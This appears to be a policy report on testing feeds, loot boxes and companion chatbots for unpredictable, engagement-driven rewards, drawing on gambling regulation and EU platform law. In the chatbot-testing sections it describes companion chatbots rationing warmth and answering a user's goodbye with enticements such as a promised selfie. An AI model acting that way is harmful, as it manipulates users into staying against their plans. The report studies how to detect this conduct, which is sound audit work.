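The EU's largest platforms have to publish risk assessments and outside audits, which can suggest where to look. *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) describes a free library that lets an AI assistant search these documents and cite the page.

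### Step 2: Estimate the reward's frequency, size and spacing

Frequency is the share of actions that bring a reward. The inspector measures spacing by counting the actions from one reward to the next. If every action has a 10% chance of reward, the average gap is 10 actions and the standard deviation, a measure of how much the gaps vary, is about 9.5. If every tenth action brings a reward, the average gap is still 10 but the standard deviation is zero.

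It also helps to calculate the chance of a reward after 5, 10 and 20 misses in a row, to see whether a reward becomes more likely as misses add up. Reward size is worth recording separately from frequency, because a feed might show a steady number of good videos but save the best for certain moments.

If n tries produce no reward, the true reward rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at the usual 95% confidence level. For example, 300 empty boxes rule out only rates above about 1%.

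### Step 3: Test for adaptive odds

Investigators outside the company mainly use automated test accounts, which researchers call sock puppets. *The DSA's Blind Spot* (2026) describes the usual procedure, in which researchers choose a question, write scenarios for particular kinds of user, have bots or people act them out, and record what the platform shows. To look for adaptive odds, an inspector would run two sets of accounts that behave identically except for one signal. For example, one set might keep closing the app after two minutes, buy something, or search for help with loneliness. The inspector would then compare the reward rates of the two sets.

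Existing audits show how to make such a comparison reliable. *Auditing Algorithmic Personalization in TikTok Comment Sections* (2026) trained 25 accounts by having them watch political videos from one side, then checked that their recommendations reflected that leaning. It gave accounts that failed the check more training and dropped any that failed again. *Empire Amplifier* (2026), an audit of YouTube in Kyrgyzstan, used each account only once so that one run could not affect the next. *Algorithmic Audit of Personalisation Drift in Polarising Topics on TikTok* (2026) gave its accounts American residential IP addresses and used a language model to label each video's topic and stance. Bots have no tastes, so testers have to define what counts as a "reward", such as a video on the topic the bot was trained to watch.

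Audits of this kind have examined which videos people see, but no published audit seems to have tested whether the good ones arrive just as a user is about to leave. *Towards an Automated Framework to Audit Youth Safety on TikTok* (2025) cites a *Wall Street Journal* investigation that used more than 100 automated accounts and found that watch time was central to what TikTok recommended. It also cites an experiment on TikTok, YouTube and Instagram in which accounts registered as 13-year-olds encountered harmful content sooner and more often than accounts of older users.

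The number of observations needed in each group depends on the two reward rates, p1 and p2:

n = 7.85 × [p1(1 − p1) + p2(1 − p2)] / (p1 − p2)^2

The 7.85 reflects two conventional standards. At 5% significance, a test reports a difference 5% of the time when there is none. At 80% power, it detects a real difference of the stated size 80% of the time. For rates of 10% and 20%, the bracket is 0.09 + 0.16 = 0.25 and the squared gap is 0.01, which gives 7.85 × 25, or about 200 observations per group. For rates of 1% and 1.5%, the formula gives about 7,700 per group. At ten seconds a try, a bot could collect both of these larger groups in about 43 hours. If each try were a $2 loot box, the test would cost about $31,000.

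These figures assume that observations are independent, but videos shown to the same account tend to resemble each other. If each account supplies m observations with a correlation of r between them, the required sample grows by a factor of 1 + (m − 1)r. The TikTok comments audit collected about 60 recommendations per account, and it cites earlier work suggesting that 30% to 50% of the feed follows a user's known interests. If videos were independent, detecting a rise in that share from 40% to 50% would take about 385 videos per group, or seven accounts with 60 videos each. With a correlation of 0.05, it would take about 1,500 videos per group, from 26 accounts.

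European law also provides a useful control by requiring very large platforms to offer a feed that is not based on profiling (Peers, *Digital Services Act*, 2026). The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, advises platforms to stop profiling a user while that feed is on (*Guidelines 3/2025 on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR*, 2026). If a signal such as early exits changes the reward rate only in the profiled feed, profiling is the likely cause.

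An inspector with access to company logs can use the company's own prediction of who will leave. The prediction must date from before the reward, because a run of dull videos makes people more likely to leave. People who are hard to please also get fewer good videos and leave more often, so it is better to compare each user with themselves at different times. The best test is to run the policy twice on the same user history, changing only the predicted chance of leaving. If the system makes no explicit prediction, the inspector can alter the part of the history that suggests the user is likely to leave, such as a series of increasingly short sessions.

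### Step 4: Compare the odds users believe with the true ones

Before showing anyone the odds, the inspector should ask people a question such as "Out of the next 100 boxes, how many do you expect to contain the rare item?" This is easier to answer than a question about percentages. Where a company publishes odds, someone also has to check that the product applies them, as South Korean officials do for loot boxes. If odds differ between users, the inspector should compare each person's estimate with that person's own odds.

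Suppose the true chance is 1% and 100 users give an average estimate of 5%, with a standard deviation of 10 points. The margin of error is about 2 points, so the average estimate is clearly too high. A few very high guesses can raise the average that much, so the test should also report the median. It should separate the results for newcomers, regulars and people who have quit, because early winners are more likely to stay.

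Even if users know the odds, the product may still exploit them. The students in Tversky and Kahneman's experiments overpaid for small chances even though they were shown the odds. The survey should therefore include a choice, for example between a 1% chance of 100 credits and 2 credits for certain. Anyone who understands the odds and still takes the chance has a longshot preference.

### Step 5: Make the same average reward predictable

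One group of users might have a 10% chance of getting 10 credits on each play, while a second group gets 10 credits on every tenth play. In a feed, only the timing of the good videos would differ. Where the product allows it, a third group should get the same reward for every action, because the hand-written algorithm in Shani-Narkiss and colleagues' experiment kept people engaged with a regular pattern. If the regular schedule also prolonged use, comparing only the first two groups could make the random schedule look harmless.

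Before starting, participants say how long they intend to use the product. A day after each session, they say whether they wish they had stopped sooner and whether they want to cut down. The analysis has to include everyone assigned to each group, even those who quit. Otherwise, the group given random rewards will consist increasingly of people who were lucky. Hochman and Erev's results suggest ending the trial with a few days without rewards, because earlier intermittent rewards are most likely to prolong use once rewards stop. In a live product, the company can make rewards more predictable for one group and leave them unchanged for the other, which exposes nobody to more risk than before.

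For averages such as minutes of use, the number of people needed in each group is

n = 15.7 / d^2

where d is the difference between the groups in standard deviations. A difference of 0.2 takes about 390 people per group and a difference of 0.1 about 1,570.

If people stay longer when rewards are random, overrun their plans and regret it, the product is exploiting uncertainty. People who stay longer without regret may simply enjoy surprises. An increase in regret without an increase in use would also matter, particularly if the group given random rewards spent more money.

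### Step 6: Check whether the effect falls on vulnerable users

The average effect can be small even when some users are seriously harmed. If random rewards add 40 minutes a day for 5% of users and nothing for the rest, average use rises by only 2 minutes a day. The inspector should choose the groups to compare in advance, using information collected before the experiment, such as age, loneliness, past spending, or scores on questionnaires about gambling or depression. Picking out the heaviest users afterwards would be circular, since heavy use is the outcome being measured.

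The test has to compare the size of the effect among vulnerable users, such as lonely people, with its size among other users. Finding a significant effect among lonely users and no significant effect among the others is weak evidence of a difference, because the second group may have been too small to show one. Detecting an overall effect of 0.2 standard deviations takes about 785 participants. Detecting that the effect is 0.2 standard deviations larger among vulnerable users takes about 3,100 if half the participants are vulnerable, and about 8,700 if only a tenth are. Recruiting extra vulnerable people is usually cheaper than enlarging the whole sample.

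### Testing chatbots

Testers have to score a chatbot's rewards before they can count them. Answer quality is easiest to score on tasks with a checkable result, such as code that either runs or doesn't. To score warmth, testers need a written scale with examples and at least two raters who don't know which version they are reading. In their audit of farewells, De Freitas and colleagues had two raters sort replies into types, and agreement ranged from 0.91 to 1 (perfect) across the six apps. Agreeing on degrees of warmth is probably harder.

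Language models can rate many more replies than people can. *Disclosure-Gated User Simulation for Companion-Agent Evaluation* (2026) has a model label each turn by a companion chatbot as one of eight moves, such as accurately naming the emotion the user has just expressed. The instructions tell the model not to give an overall score or accept "vague empathy". A program then calculates rates from the labels. Another language model plays the user. It holds back more personal details until the companion has earned them and pulls back when let down, which gives the companion something to respond to over many turns.

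To find out whether a chatbot rations warmth, an inspector can generate 50 replies from the same point in a conversation, say the twentieth message, and score each for warmth. The average shows how warm the chatbot tends to be at that point, and the spread shows how much its warmth varies through random sampling. Repeating this at other points shows whether the average rises and falls. If individual replies vary but the average stays level, the user still gets an intermittent reward, but there is no sign that the system learned during training when to give it.

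The inspector then changes only the last message, perhaps to "I might delete this app tomorrow", and generates 50 more replies. That is enough to detect a difference of a little over half a standard deviation within that conversation, but the inspector needs to repeat the test across many conversations. A chatbot might reply more warmly to any upset user, so a third version of the message should express equal distress without hinting that the user might leave.

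Outsiders often can't automate conversations with the real product. *A Framework for Auditing Chatbots for Dialect-Based Quality-of-Service Harms* (2025) discusses testing a programmable copy instead, which is faster and usually cheaper but may behave differently. It recommends at least a small manual audit of the real chatbot to check that the copy behaves like it. For a companion app, a copy built on the same language model could lack the app's memory, hidden instructions and safety filters, any of which might affect the timing of rewards.

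Relying on simulated users is a further weakness, because they don't behave quite like people. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 451 people with 31 language models playing users across 165 tasks. The models were too cooperative, wrote too uniformly, seldom showed realistic frustration and gave more positive feedback than people did. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) found that an AI agent's measured success on retail tasks shifted by up to 9 percentage points depending on which model played the customer. The match with real users was worst for speakers of African American Vernacular English and Indian English. Simulation does better at some comparisons. *MirrorBench* (2026) cites a study in which simulated users ranked AI assistants much as people did, though only for maths tutoring and document writing.

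None of that research concerned companionship, but an overly patient simulated user is a particular problem here. It may never seem about to leave, so it would not trigger a chatbot policy that responds to users leaving. An inspector can script moments when the user starts to leave, and repeat the test with a second simulator. These tests can show what the chatbot does, but finding out whether people stay longer or regret it requires studying real users.

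A company could also replay the same conversations with its model before and after training on engagement, keeping the temperature and instructions the same. It would need a third model given the same amount of training on a different target, because any further training might change the chatbot's warmth. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook updated online, describes the training of chatbots' characters as largely unexplored in the public literature as of mid-2026. No published study seems to compare the timing of a commercial chatbot's rewards before and after engagement training.

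### What outsiders can test and what needs company data

| Step | From outside | With company data or cooperation |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Name the reward | Use the product, interview users, read risk reports | Read the training target and internal research |
| 2. Measure it | Count rewards on test accounts or in donated records | Calculate rates for every user |
| 3. Adaptive odds | Vary signals that a test account can give | Use the company's predictions and rerun the policy |
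| 4. Believed odds | Survey users, if the true odds are known | Compare with each user's own odds |
| 5. Predictable rewards | Build a mock product or alter a feed on volunteers' devices | Run the experiment in the live product |
| 6. Vulnerable users | Recruit volunteers by questionnaire | Study past use and spending across all users |

Outsiders can show that a product's odds respond to particular signals, and can sometimes show that unpredictability makes people use the product for longer. They can't rule out that the odds also respond to signals they didn't think to test, or show how many people these adjustments affect.

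Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act is meant to narrow this gap. It gives researchers access to public data and, if they pass an official vetting process, to data that platforms hold privately. Researchers apply for private data through an online portal, and a national regulator sends the request to the company, according to Coimisiún na Meán's *DSA Article 40 Data Access Frequently Asked Questions* (2025). Coimisiún na Meán, the Irish media regulator, handles most large platforms because they have their EU base in Ireland.

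The public route is of limited use for counting rewards because its data can differ from what ordinary users see, as *Platforms' Research API Data Access* (2026) reports. The private route could supply nearly everything on the right of the table. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2050* (2025) gives examples of what researchers may request, including records of what individual users were shown and how they engaged with it, the data behind personalised recommendations, and the results of A/B tests, which show different versions of a feature to different users.

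The EU's data access route for vetted researchers has produced little so far. Regulators had received 49 applications by 19 May 2026 (European Commission, *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers*, 2026). In mid-September, Bruns reported from a conference talk by the social scientist Katrin Weller that regulators had approved none (*Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act*, 2026). Goanta and Iamnitchi applied for TikTok data on the day the portal opened in October 2025 (*If at first you don't succeed*, 2026). Their application was rejected almost four months later for failing five of seven criteria. They had not justified the data and time periods well enough, and their proof of university employment was in the wrong language. They advise treating an application as a legal procedure and involving the university's lawyers and security staff from the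 start.

The extra duties in the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) only partly cover chatbots. The Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large search engine in August 2026, and the duties apply from January 2027. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) point out in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* that it is unsettled how far the designation extends beyond search to ordinary chat. A companion app with fewer than 45 million monthly users in the EU is below the usual threshold for these duties.

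Regulators can often demand more data than researchers can. In October 2026, London's High Court rejected a challenge by Meta, TikTok and X to data requests from Ofcom, the British online safety regulator, according to The Straits Times' *Meta, TikTok, X lose legal challenge against British watchdog* (2026). Ofcom wanted figures on content moderation and exposure to harmful posts. The companies called the requests disproportionate, and the court disagreed. A request for logs of when rewards arrive would raise different legal questions, but the ruling suggests that cost alone is a weak defence.

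### How a test can mislead

The policy may change during the test. Laboratories can certify a gambling machine because its software stays fixed, whereas a feed may behave differently after its next round of training. If an inspector runs one set of accounts in March and the other in April, an update could account for the whole difference between them. The inspector should run both sets at the same time and repeat the test some weeks later. *The DSA's Blind Spot* lists the known weaknesses of such audits, including low reproducibility and results that soon go out of date. It also matters which version of the product is tested. *When 'For You' Isn't For You* (2026), which developed a method for TikTok's phone app, reports that most earlier sock-puppet audits of TikTok used the website.

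The inspector may also have measured the wrong reward. They could score every compliment in a companion app when users were waiting for new pictures of the character, or count good videos on a feed that people open for the comments. Inspectors can reduce this risk by interviewing users before the test and by checking whether people are more likely to continue after the supposed reward than after other outcomes. If they aren't, inspectors can conclude little about the product from finding that the reward's timing is harmless.

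Use alone does not show harm. People who open a language app every day may be learning from it, and a feed that loses users after a change may have become dull. Step 5 therefore asks about plans and regret. The answers can be wrong, since people may report regret because they think they should, or fail to notice a habit. Broken plans, later regret and failed attempts to cut down are more convincing together than any one of them alone.

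### What result would clear a product

A test may find no difference because it was too small to detect one. With 200 observations per group and an observed reward rate of 10% in both, the true rates could still differ by nearly 6 percentage points. Likewise, De Freitas and colleagues found no manipulative farewells in 200 replies from Flourish, but the true rate could still be as high as 1.5%.

A regulator should therefore decide in advance how large a difference it would tolerate, and require evidence that the true difference is smaller. If the limit is 2 percentage points either side of a 10% rate, and the odds are in fact equal, an inspector needs about 3,900 observations per group for an 80% chance of showing that the difference is within the limit. For the experiment in step 5, a limit of 0.1 standard deviations requires about 1,700 people per group. Setting a limit in advance also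 helps with very large samples, which make trivial differences statistically significant.

To pass, a product would have to keep its odds within the limit, regardless of whether it predicted that a user would leave, spend money or become distressed. Users would also need a roughly accurate idea of the odds. Compared with predictable rewards, unpredictable ones could not increase use, spending or regret by more than the limit, either among vulnerable users or across all users. The rewards could still vary. A pass would cover only the rewards and version tested, so a company that retrained the policy on a new target would need to test it again.

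## What gambling regulation requires of machines and operators

Slot machines already go through outside testing of this kind before the public can play them. Regulators license the manufacturer, have a laboratory check the odds, and control later changes to the game. Over time they have added rules about speed, sound and marketing.

Britain's rules for online games are in the Gambling Commission's *Remote gambling and software technical standards (RTS)* (2021), last updated on 31 October 2025. Nevada divides its rules for casino machines between the Nevada Gaming Commission's *Regulation 14* (2026) and the more detailed Nevada Gaming Control Board's *Technical Standards for Gaming Devices and Associated Equipment* (2026). Other regulators borrow from GLI-11, a standard written by a private testing company, Gaming Laboratories International (2016). The company asked regulators and manufacturers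 for comments before releasing version 3.0, which the Massachusetts Gaming Commission made binding, with amendments.

Each tool relies on something that gambling products have and a feed or chatbot may lack.

| Tool | What it presupposes | Equivalent in a feed or chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Certified randomness | A random number generator that a laboratory can test | Weak: a fair draw of words reveals little about the reply |
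| Fixed odds | A game whose odds someone has written down | Good for card draws and item drops, hard for learned policies |
| Published odds or average return | A defined prize with a known chance | Good for card draws, estimates only for good videos or warm replies |
| Near-miss ban | A result that exists before the software displays it | Narrow: false reports of what nearly happened |
| No celebration of losses | A stake and a payout in the same units | Paid draws only |
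| Minimum time per play | Separate plays that the user starts | Good: no autoplay, or a pause between items |
| No pressure to continue | A clear sign that the user wants to stop | Very good for chatbots |
| Stake and loss limits | A price for each play | Spending caps, or time limits where use is free |
| Self-exclusion | Verified identity and licensed operators | Possible within one service, no shared scheme |
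| Limits on personalised marketing | Personal data and a record of consent | Direct |

### Certified randomness

When a player presses the button, a slot machine draws a random number, converts it to a usable range, matches it to symbols, works out whether those symbols win and displays them. The Nevada Gaming Control Board's *Technical Policies for Gaming Devices and Associated Equipment* treats all of these steps as part of the random selection. A manufacturer therefore can't rig a later step and defend the machine by showing that the first number was drawn fairly.

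Nevada requires a gaming machine's random selection of outcomes to pass a chi-squared test, which compares how often each outcome occurred with how often it was expected to. If a game should pay on 10% of plays, a laboratory running 10,000 plays expects 1,000 wins and 9,000 losses. If it gets 1,100 wins, the chi-squared statistic is 100²/1,000 + 100²/9,000, or 11.1. The limit at Nevada's 95% level is 3.84, so the machine fails. With 1,050 wins, the statistic is 2.8 and the machine passes.

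Software approved in Nevada from 1 January 2027 will also need a cryptographically secure random number generator, designed to resist attack by someone who has learned its past or present state. Britain requires results to be "acceptably random". Under the Gambling Commission's *Testing strategy for compliance with remote gambling and software technical standards*, an approved test house audits games every year.

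A product could pass the chi-squared test and still have adaptive odds. If newcomers win 15% of the time and regulars 5%, and each group makes 5,000 plays, the laboratory will count about 1,000 wins in 10,000, the same as with fixed odds of 10%. The draw is fair in both groups, but the software changes the odds beforehand. To detect this, the laboratory has to read the program or compare the groups.

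For a chatbot, this gap covers nearly everything that matters. A laboratory could certify that the software draws each token according to the model's probabilities, but training sets those probabilities, so a model that had learned to give warm replies only sparingly would still pass.

### Approval of a fixed program

Nevada's gaming laboratory can demand two working models of a new machine, take them apart and write an explanation of how the machine works. The manufacturer must then certify under penalty of perjury that the explanation is correct. The state may also test the machine in a casino for up to 180 days, during which the manufacturer can't alter it without permission. After approval, any change to the software that determines wins and losses needs written permission, and the machine checks its programs against the approved copies each time it starts.

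If AI products needed approval for changes, as slot machines do in Nevada, a company that retrained its recommender every night would need a new approval each time. Nevada exempts changes to graphics and sound, unless players need them to understand the game. That exemption works for slot machines because the prize is money. In a companion chatbot, the manner of speaking may itself be the reward, so nobody could separate changes in presentation from changes that need approval.

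Nevada handles games of skill differently, because no laboratory can calculate in advance how much their players will win. Each machine must compare its actual payout with the theoretical one every 10,000 games, separately for each paytable. If the two differ by more than 4% in three checks in a row, the machine must shut down. This is probably the best model in gambling law for a product that learns, because the regulator sets a range and the product is monitored in use. Such a rule would still need a reward that someone can count, and the average can stay within the range while some users get far less than others.

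### Odds that respond to the player

Some gambling machines have been designed to pay out less after a large win and more after a long run of losses, so that they reach their target payout percentage sooner. The Gambling Commission calls these compensated games and bans them online. Nevada prohibits machines from changing any function based on the share of bets they have actually kept.

Both bans target machines that respond to their own takings. The British guidance goes further and rules out any intervention, automatic or manual, that changes "the probabilities of game outcomes occurring during play". This seems to cover software that improves the odds because it predicts that a player is about to leave. To change a game's odds, an operator must take the game offline and then show a notice such as "new odds". A clause in the rules allowing changes at any time is not acceptable.

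The Nevada Gaming Commission lets a machine use an "identifier" (a specific and verifiable fact about a player) to decide which games that person sees. Suppose a casino has one approved game that returns 96% of stakes in frequent small wins and another that returns 92%, mostly in rare jackpots. It could offer the second to people whose records suggest they prefer longshots. Over 1,000 spins at $1, those players would lose $80 on average instead of $40, even though both games would pass every test of their odds.

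A feed's recommender only chooses which items to offer, so a rule that fixed the odds inside each item but left that choice free would barely affect the feed. A ban on adaptive odds for AI, however it is worded, would have to cover the choice of items too.

Each time a system assigns an identifier to a player, Nevada requires it to log the date, the category and the basis for the assignment, and to keep the log for at least 30 days. The basis can include activity on social media. An inspector looking for adaptive odds in a feed would want much the same record. However, a neural network's estimate that someone is 70% likely to quit may not count as a verifiable fact about the player, and the definition of an identifier contains no reference to predictions.

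Another British rule requires a site's play-for-free version of a game to represent the odds of the paid version accurately and not to produce too many wins. Regulators already restrict, then, one form of the generous early rewards that taught Ferster and Skinner's pigeons to persist. An equivalent rule for companion apps would stop them from giving better replies during a free trial than after payment.

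### Odds and average returns on display

Britain requires information about the chance of winning to be easily available before a customer bets. The Gambling Commission accepts several forms, including the probability of each win and the return to player, which is the average share of stakes that a game pays back. Nevada requires a machine to display the odds of its top advertised prize only if they are longer than 100 million to one. A person playing every 2.5 seconds without a break would need almost eight years to make 100 million plays.

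Return to player is a poor indicator of how unlikely a win is. The four schedules in the earlier example would all have the same return to player, although one pays every time and another pays once in a thousand plays.

People also misread the payout figure, and its wording clearly affects how many understand it. In Britain in 2020, Newall, Walasek and Ludvig tested two descriptions of the same game, one stating an average payout of 90% and the other stating that the game keeps 10% of all money bet. In a survey of 407 gamblers, 45.6% understood the first and 66.5% understood the second. In a separate experiment with 399 gamblers, those who read the second description thought they had less chance of winning than those who read the first. Neither study measured whether anyone then gambled less.

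Regulators also control what a machine implies about the odds. Nevada bans words such as "Due" and "Ready to Hit", and *Game Behaviour*, from Ontario's gambling regulator, the AGCO, has almost identical wording. This rule doesn't depend on a fixed game or a certified random number generator, so it could apply unchanged to a chatbot that told a user a rare card was bound to turn up soon.

### Near misses and the virtual reel

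A mechanical reel with 22 stops can't offer very long odds. With one jackpot symbol on each of three reels, the jackpot comes up on average once in 22 × 22 × 22 = 10,648 spins. In 1984 Inge Telnaes patented a way round this. A computer draws from a longer list of virtual stops, each of which corresponds to a physical position on the reel. A manufacturer can assign many virtual stops to a blank and only one to the jackpot symbol.

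Suppose a reel has 64 virtual stops, with one assigned to the jackpot symbol and five to each of the blanks on either side of it. The jackpot symbol has a 1 in 64 chance of landing on the payline and a 10 in 64 chance of landing directly above or below it, so the near miss is ten times as likely. On an evenly weighted reel, it would be twice as likely.

The effect is larger across three such reels. The jackpot comes up once in 262,144 spins. But the window also shows the rows above and below the payline, so each reel displays its jackpot symbol 11 times in 64, and all three symbols appear together once in about 197 spins. A player therefore sees all three 1,331 times for every jackpot, compared with 27 times on evenly weighted 22-stop reels, and would badly overestimate the odds if they judged by what appears in the window.

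In 1989, Nevada's regulators had to decide which near misses to allow on slot machines. Machines made by Universal, a Japanese manufacturer, first drew a result at random. If the result was a loss, a second program chose which losing combination to display, and it favoured combinations on the payline that looked close to a jackpot. The regulators barred this method. They still allowed the near misses above and below the payline that come from weighting a virtual reel, because the random draw itself determines what those machines display. Nevada's minimum standards for machines date from July 1989.

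Gaming Laboratories International's *GLI-11* (2000), an early version of the standard, made the same distinction. Its "No Near Miss" rule barred any "variable secondary decision" after the draw that affects what the player sees. The stated purpose was to stop a top symbol that seldom lands on the payline from often appearing beside it, yet a weighted reel produces this effect without a second decision. An earlier version had mentioned a symbol ratio of 9:1, which Gaming Laboratories International removed because it "inhibited one type of technology disproportionately". If that ratio compared appearances beside the line with appearances on it, the reel in the example would have exceeded it.

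The current British standards likewise forbid replacing one losing result with another. They also more broadly ban features that mislead customers about the odds, which might cover heavily weighted reels, although the guidance doesn't mention them. Nevada's 2026 standards don't mention near misses, but they require any symbol on display to be available for selection, and they restrict bonus rounds in which the player picks a box. If the prize was the same whichever box the player chose, the machine can't show larger prizes in the others afterwards.

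Since near misses do not reliably prolong play in experiments, the case for these rules rests mainly on honesty about the odds. An AI product could break the same principle by showing a near miss that never happened. A dating app might tell a user they had just missed a match when nobody had swiped yes, or an animation might slow down over a rare card that the draw had already ruled out. An investigator could check for either by comparing the recorded result with what the screen showed. The rule would not cover a recommender that only put dull videos next to good ones.

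### Celebrated losses, speed and pressure to continue

British online casinos may no longer use winning sounds or visual effects when a payout is no larger than the stake. The rule has applied to slots since October 2021, the deadline given in Chambers and Partners' *Gambling Commission announces measures to make online casino games safer by design*. It has applied to other casino games since 17 January 2025.

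A 2015 experiment by Dixon and colleagues supports the rule. In it, 157 people played 300 spins on a simulated slot machine. With the usual winning sounds, most players later classed these losses as wins and overestimated how often they had won. When the losses came with a negative sound, most classed them correctly and their estimates were accurate. The winning sounds created a false belief that the rule can remove, but the experiment did not show that players with a correct count stop sooner. A video feed has no stake in the same units as its reward, so an inspector could not tell which videos were losses. Paid card draws in a companion app are closer to slot machine spins, if the cards have a price.

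The 2025 changes followed a promise in *High stakes*, the UK government's plan for gambling reform, to remove design features known to increase risk. Wiggin's *Remote game design changes* lists six changes, which the regulator confirmed in May 2024. They mostly extend the slot rules to other online games, as Babayemi explains in *Reminder*. Each play of a slot must now last at least 2.5 seconds, which allows up to 1,440 spins an hour. Each play of any other casino game must last at least 5 seconds, except in poker between customers. Customers must start each play themselves, which rules out auto-play, and operators can't offer buttons that hurry the result. The screen must also show how long the session has lasted and how much the customer has won or lost. Nevada still permits auto-play on its machines if the player deliberately switches it on and has time to stop it between games.

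Evidence that slower games reduce harm is limited. Sharpe and colleagues observed 779 people in Australian clubs and hotels in 2005, playing both ordinary gambling machines and modified ones. Slowing the reels from about 3.5 to 5 seconds had no clear benefit. The British regulator's own early assessment of the 2021 slot rules found that play had become less intense without a rise in stakes, but several rules had changed together and there was no comparison group.

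Monge Roffarello and De Luca tested a counterpart to the auto-play ban for feeds, a change to TikTok that made users start each video themselves. A minimum time between chatbot replies would be less useful, because it would slow every conversation for people who need an answer quickly.

The British rule on customers who want to stop gambling fits chatbots better than any rule on random numbers. Gambling products must not actively encourage customers to continue "after they have indicated that they wish to stop", and the Gambling Commission gives the example of offering a free game to someone who has chosen to leave. A companion chatbot that answers a goodbye with the promise of a selfie does nearly the same thing. The rule depends on a recognisable sign that the user wants to leave, such as a typed goodbye, and doesn't require a stake or fixed odds. On a feed, the sign is usually just closing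 the app, so the rule would apply mainly to notifications sent straight afterwards.

### Stake limits and loss limits

Britain capped stakes on online slots at £5 a spin for adults aged 25 and over from 9 April 2025, and at £2 for those aged 18 to 24 from 21 May. Together with the minimum time per spin, the caps limit how fast anyone can lose money. At 1,440 spins an hour on a game that returns 96% of stakes, the average loss is £288 an hour at £5 a spin and about £115 at £2.

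A lower maximum bet was the only change Sharpe and colleagues tested that seemed likely to reduce harm. On machines with a limit of one Australian dollar, people played for less time, made fewer bets and lost less. Problem gamblers were also more likely than others to bet above a dollar, so the cap mostly affected them.

When one product is capped, people can switch to another. In April 2019 Britain cut the maximum stake on roulette-style machines in betting shops from £100 to £2. At one bet every 20 seconds, this lowered the most a player could stake in an hour from £18,000 to £360. But the same terminals also offered slot games at £2 every 2.5 seconds, or £2,880 an hour, and spending on those games rose. The cap still removed the most extreme losses. The £5 cap on online slots is less severe, since most stakes were already well below that. Total revenue from these games was higher in the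 months after the cap took effect than a year earlier.

Limits that customers set for themselves have a weaker record. British operators must ask new customers to set a limit, make setting one the default, and leave the amount blank, with no suggested figures. A customer who wants a higher limit must wait at least 24 hours and then confirm the request, while a reduction normally applies at once. The delay is a sensible response to the broken plans that Heimer and colleagues found, because the customer must still want the increase a day later.

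Asking people to set a limit may achieve little. In a trial published in 2019, Ivanova, Magnusson and Carlbring prompted some of 4,328 new customers of a Nordic gambling site to set a deposit limit. Prompted customers were more likely to set one, but over the next 90 days the two groups lost similar amounts. Reminders during play look more promising. Auer, Hopfgartner and Griffiths studied records of 54,002 customers of Norway's state operator, where everyone has a loss limit. Customers who were told they had reached 80% of their limit went on to spend less than comparable customers who weren't told. The reminders were not assigned at random, so some of the difference may reflect who received them.

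Since 28 February 2025, according to Wiggin, British operators have also had to check customers for financial vulnerability once their net deposits reach £150 in 30 days. The check uses public records such as bankruptcies. A companion app that sells card draws could fairly easily apply a similar check or a spending cap. A free feed has no price per play, and a time limit is only a rough substitute, because one person may find an hour of use worthwhile and another may regret it.

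### Self-exclusion

Since March 2020, every online operator licensed in Britain has had to take part in GAMSTOP, a scheme that lets people block themselves from all of these operators with one request. They choose a period of six months, one year or five years and can't lift the block before the period ends, which makes it much stronger than a limit that the user can remove with one tap.

The effect of self-exclusion is hard to measure, because people who exclude themselves have already decided to change. A small French trial by Caillon and colleagues in 2019 avoided this problem by randomly assigning 60 at-risk online gamblers to a seven-day exclusion or to none. After two weeks, the excluded gamblers were gambling no less. After two months, they reported less desire to gamble, but a week is a short exclusion and 60 people are too few to settle whether self-exclusion works.

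A shared self-exclusion scheme works only if operators know who their customers are and can lose a licence for letting an excluded person in. Most feeds and chatbots verify identity loosely or not at all, and a user blocked from one companion app can download another. GAMSTOP has a similar gap, because people it excludes can still use unlicensed gambling sites. Even without a shared scheme, a single service could offer a lock that the user can't undo early, and it could stop sending that person notifications.

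### Personal data and AI in betting

Technical standards barely cover how an operator decides whom to target, so courts in Britain have considered that question under data protection law. In *RTM v Bonne Terre*, decided in January 2025, a recovering gambling addict sued the companies behind Sky Betting and Gaming. They had used cookies and his account records to profile him and send him personalised marketing, and they argued that he had consented.

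In the High Court, Mrs Justice Collins Rice ruled in his favour, holding that his consent was not legally effective because his gambling problem had impaired his ability to choose freely. Her conclusion did not depend on whether the companies knew about his condition, which makes the ruling a problem for any business that relies on tick-box consent from people it can't see. However, she tied it closely to this man's circumstances. It was a first-instance decision, so anyone relying on it should check how the appeal courts have since treated the test of consent.

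A feed or companion app that relied on a compulsive user's consent to profile them could face the same argument in an English court, because the reasoning does not depend on a bet or a gambling licence. The argument would be different if the company relied on another legal ground, such as its own legitimate interests. Since May 2025, British gambling operators have also had to let customers choose which products they receive marketing about and by which channels.

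In the US, the proposed SAFE Bet Act, which Representative Paul Tonko and Senator Richard Blumenthal introduced in 2024 and again in 2025, would bar sports betting companies from using AI to track a customer's gambling habits, tailor offers to that customer or create products such as microbets, which are bets on small events like the next pitch. The bill would restrict how companies choose what to offer, which Nevada's machine rules do not.

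Defining the ban by technology may cause trouble, since an operator could target customers almost as well with a simple statistical model and dispute whether it counts as AI. A strict ban on tracking could also hinder customer protection, because British operators have to monitor customers for signs of harm and use many of the same records to do so. A ban on using predictions to increase betting would still let operators use the same predictions to offer help.

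## What loot box rules require and how well they have worked

Players pay for a loot box and receive a random prize, but few countries license loot boxes as gambling. Governments have instead tried bans, published odds, age ratings, consumer law and industry promises. Researchers have played the top-selling games to count how many comply. Their results are useful for writing rules for AI products, which also mostly fall outside gambling law.

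### Why most loot boxes are not gambling in law

Most gambling laws apply only where there is a stake, chance and a prize worth money. Loot boxes usually involve a stake and chance. *Regulating Loot Boxes as Gambling* explains that the player pays a set amount for each attempt and gets a random reward whose value, both in the game and outside it, is uncertain.

Loot boxes are hard to regulate as gambling under Britain's Gambling Act 2005 because the Act requires the prize in a game of chance to be money or money's worth, and an item that players can use only inside a game usually isn't. In 2022 the UK government concluded that loot boxes do not meet the Act's definition of gambling, according to *Government steps up industry pressure on loot box protections* (2026) by DCMS, the government department responsible for culture and media.

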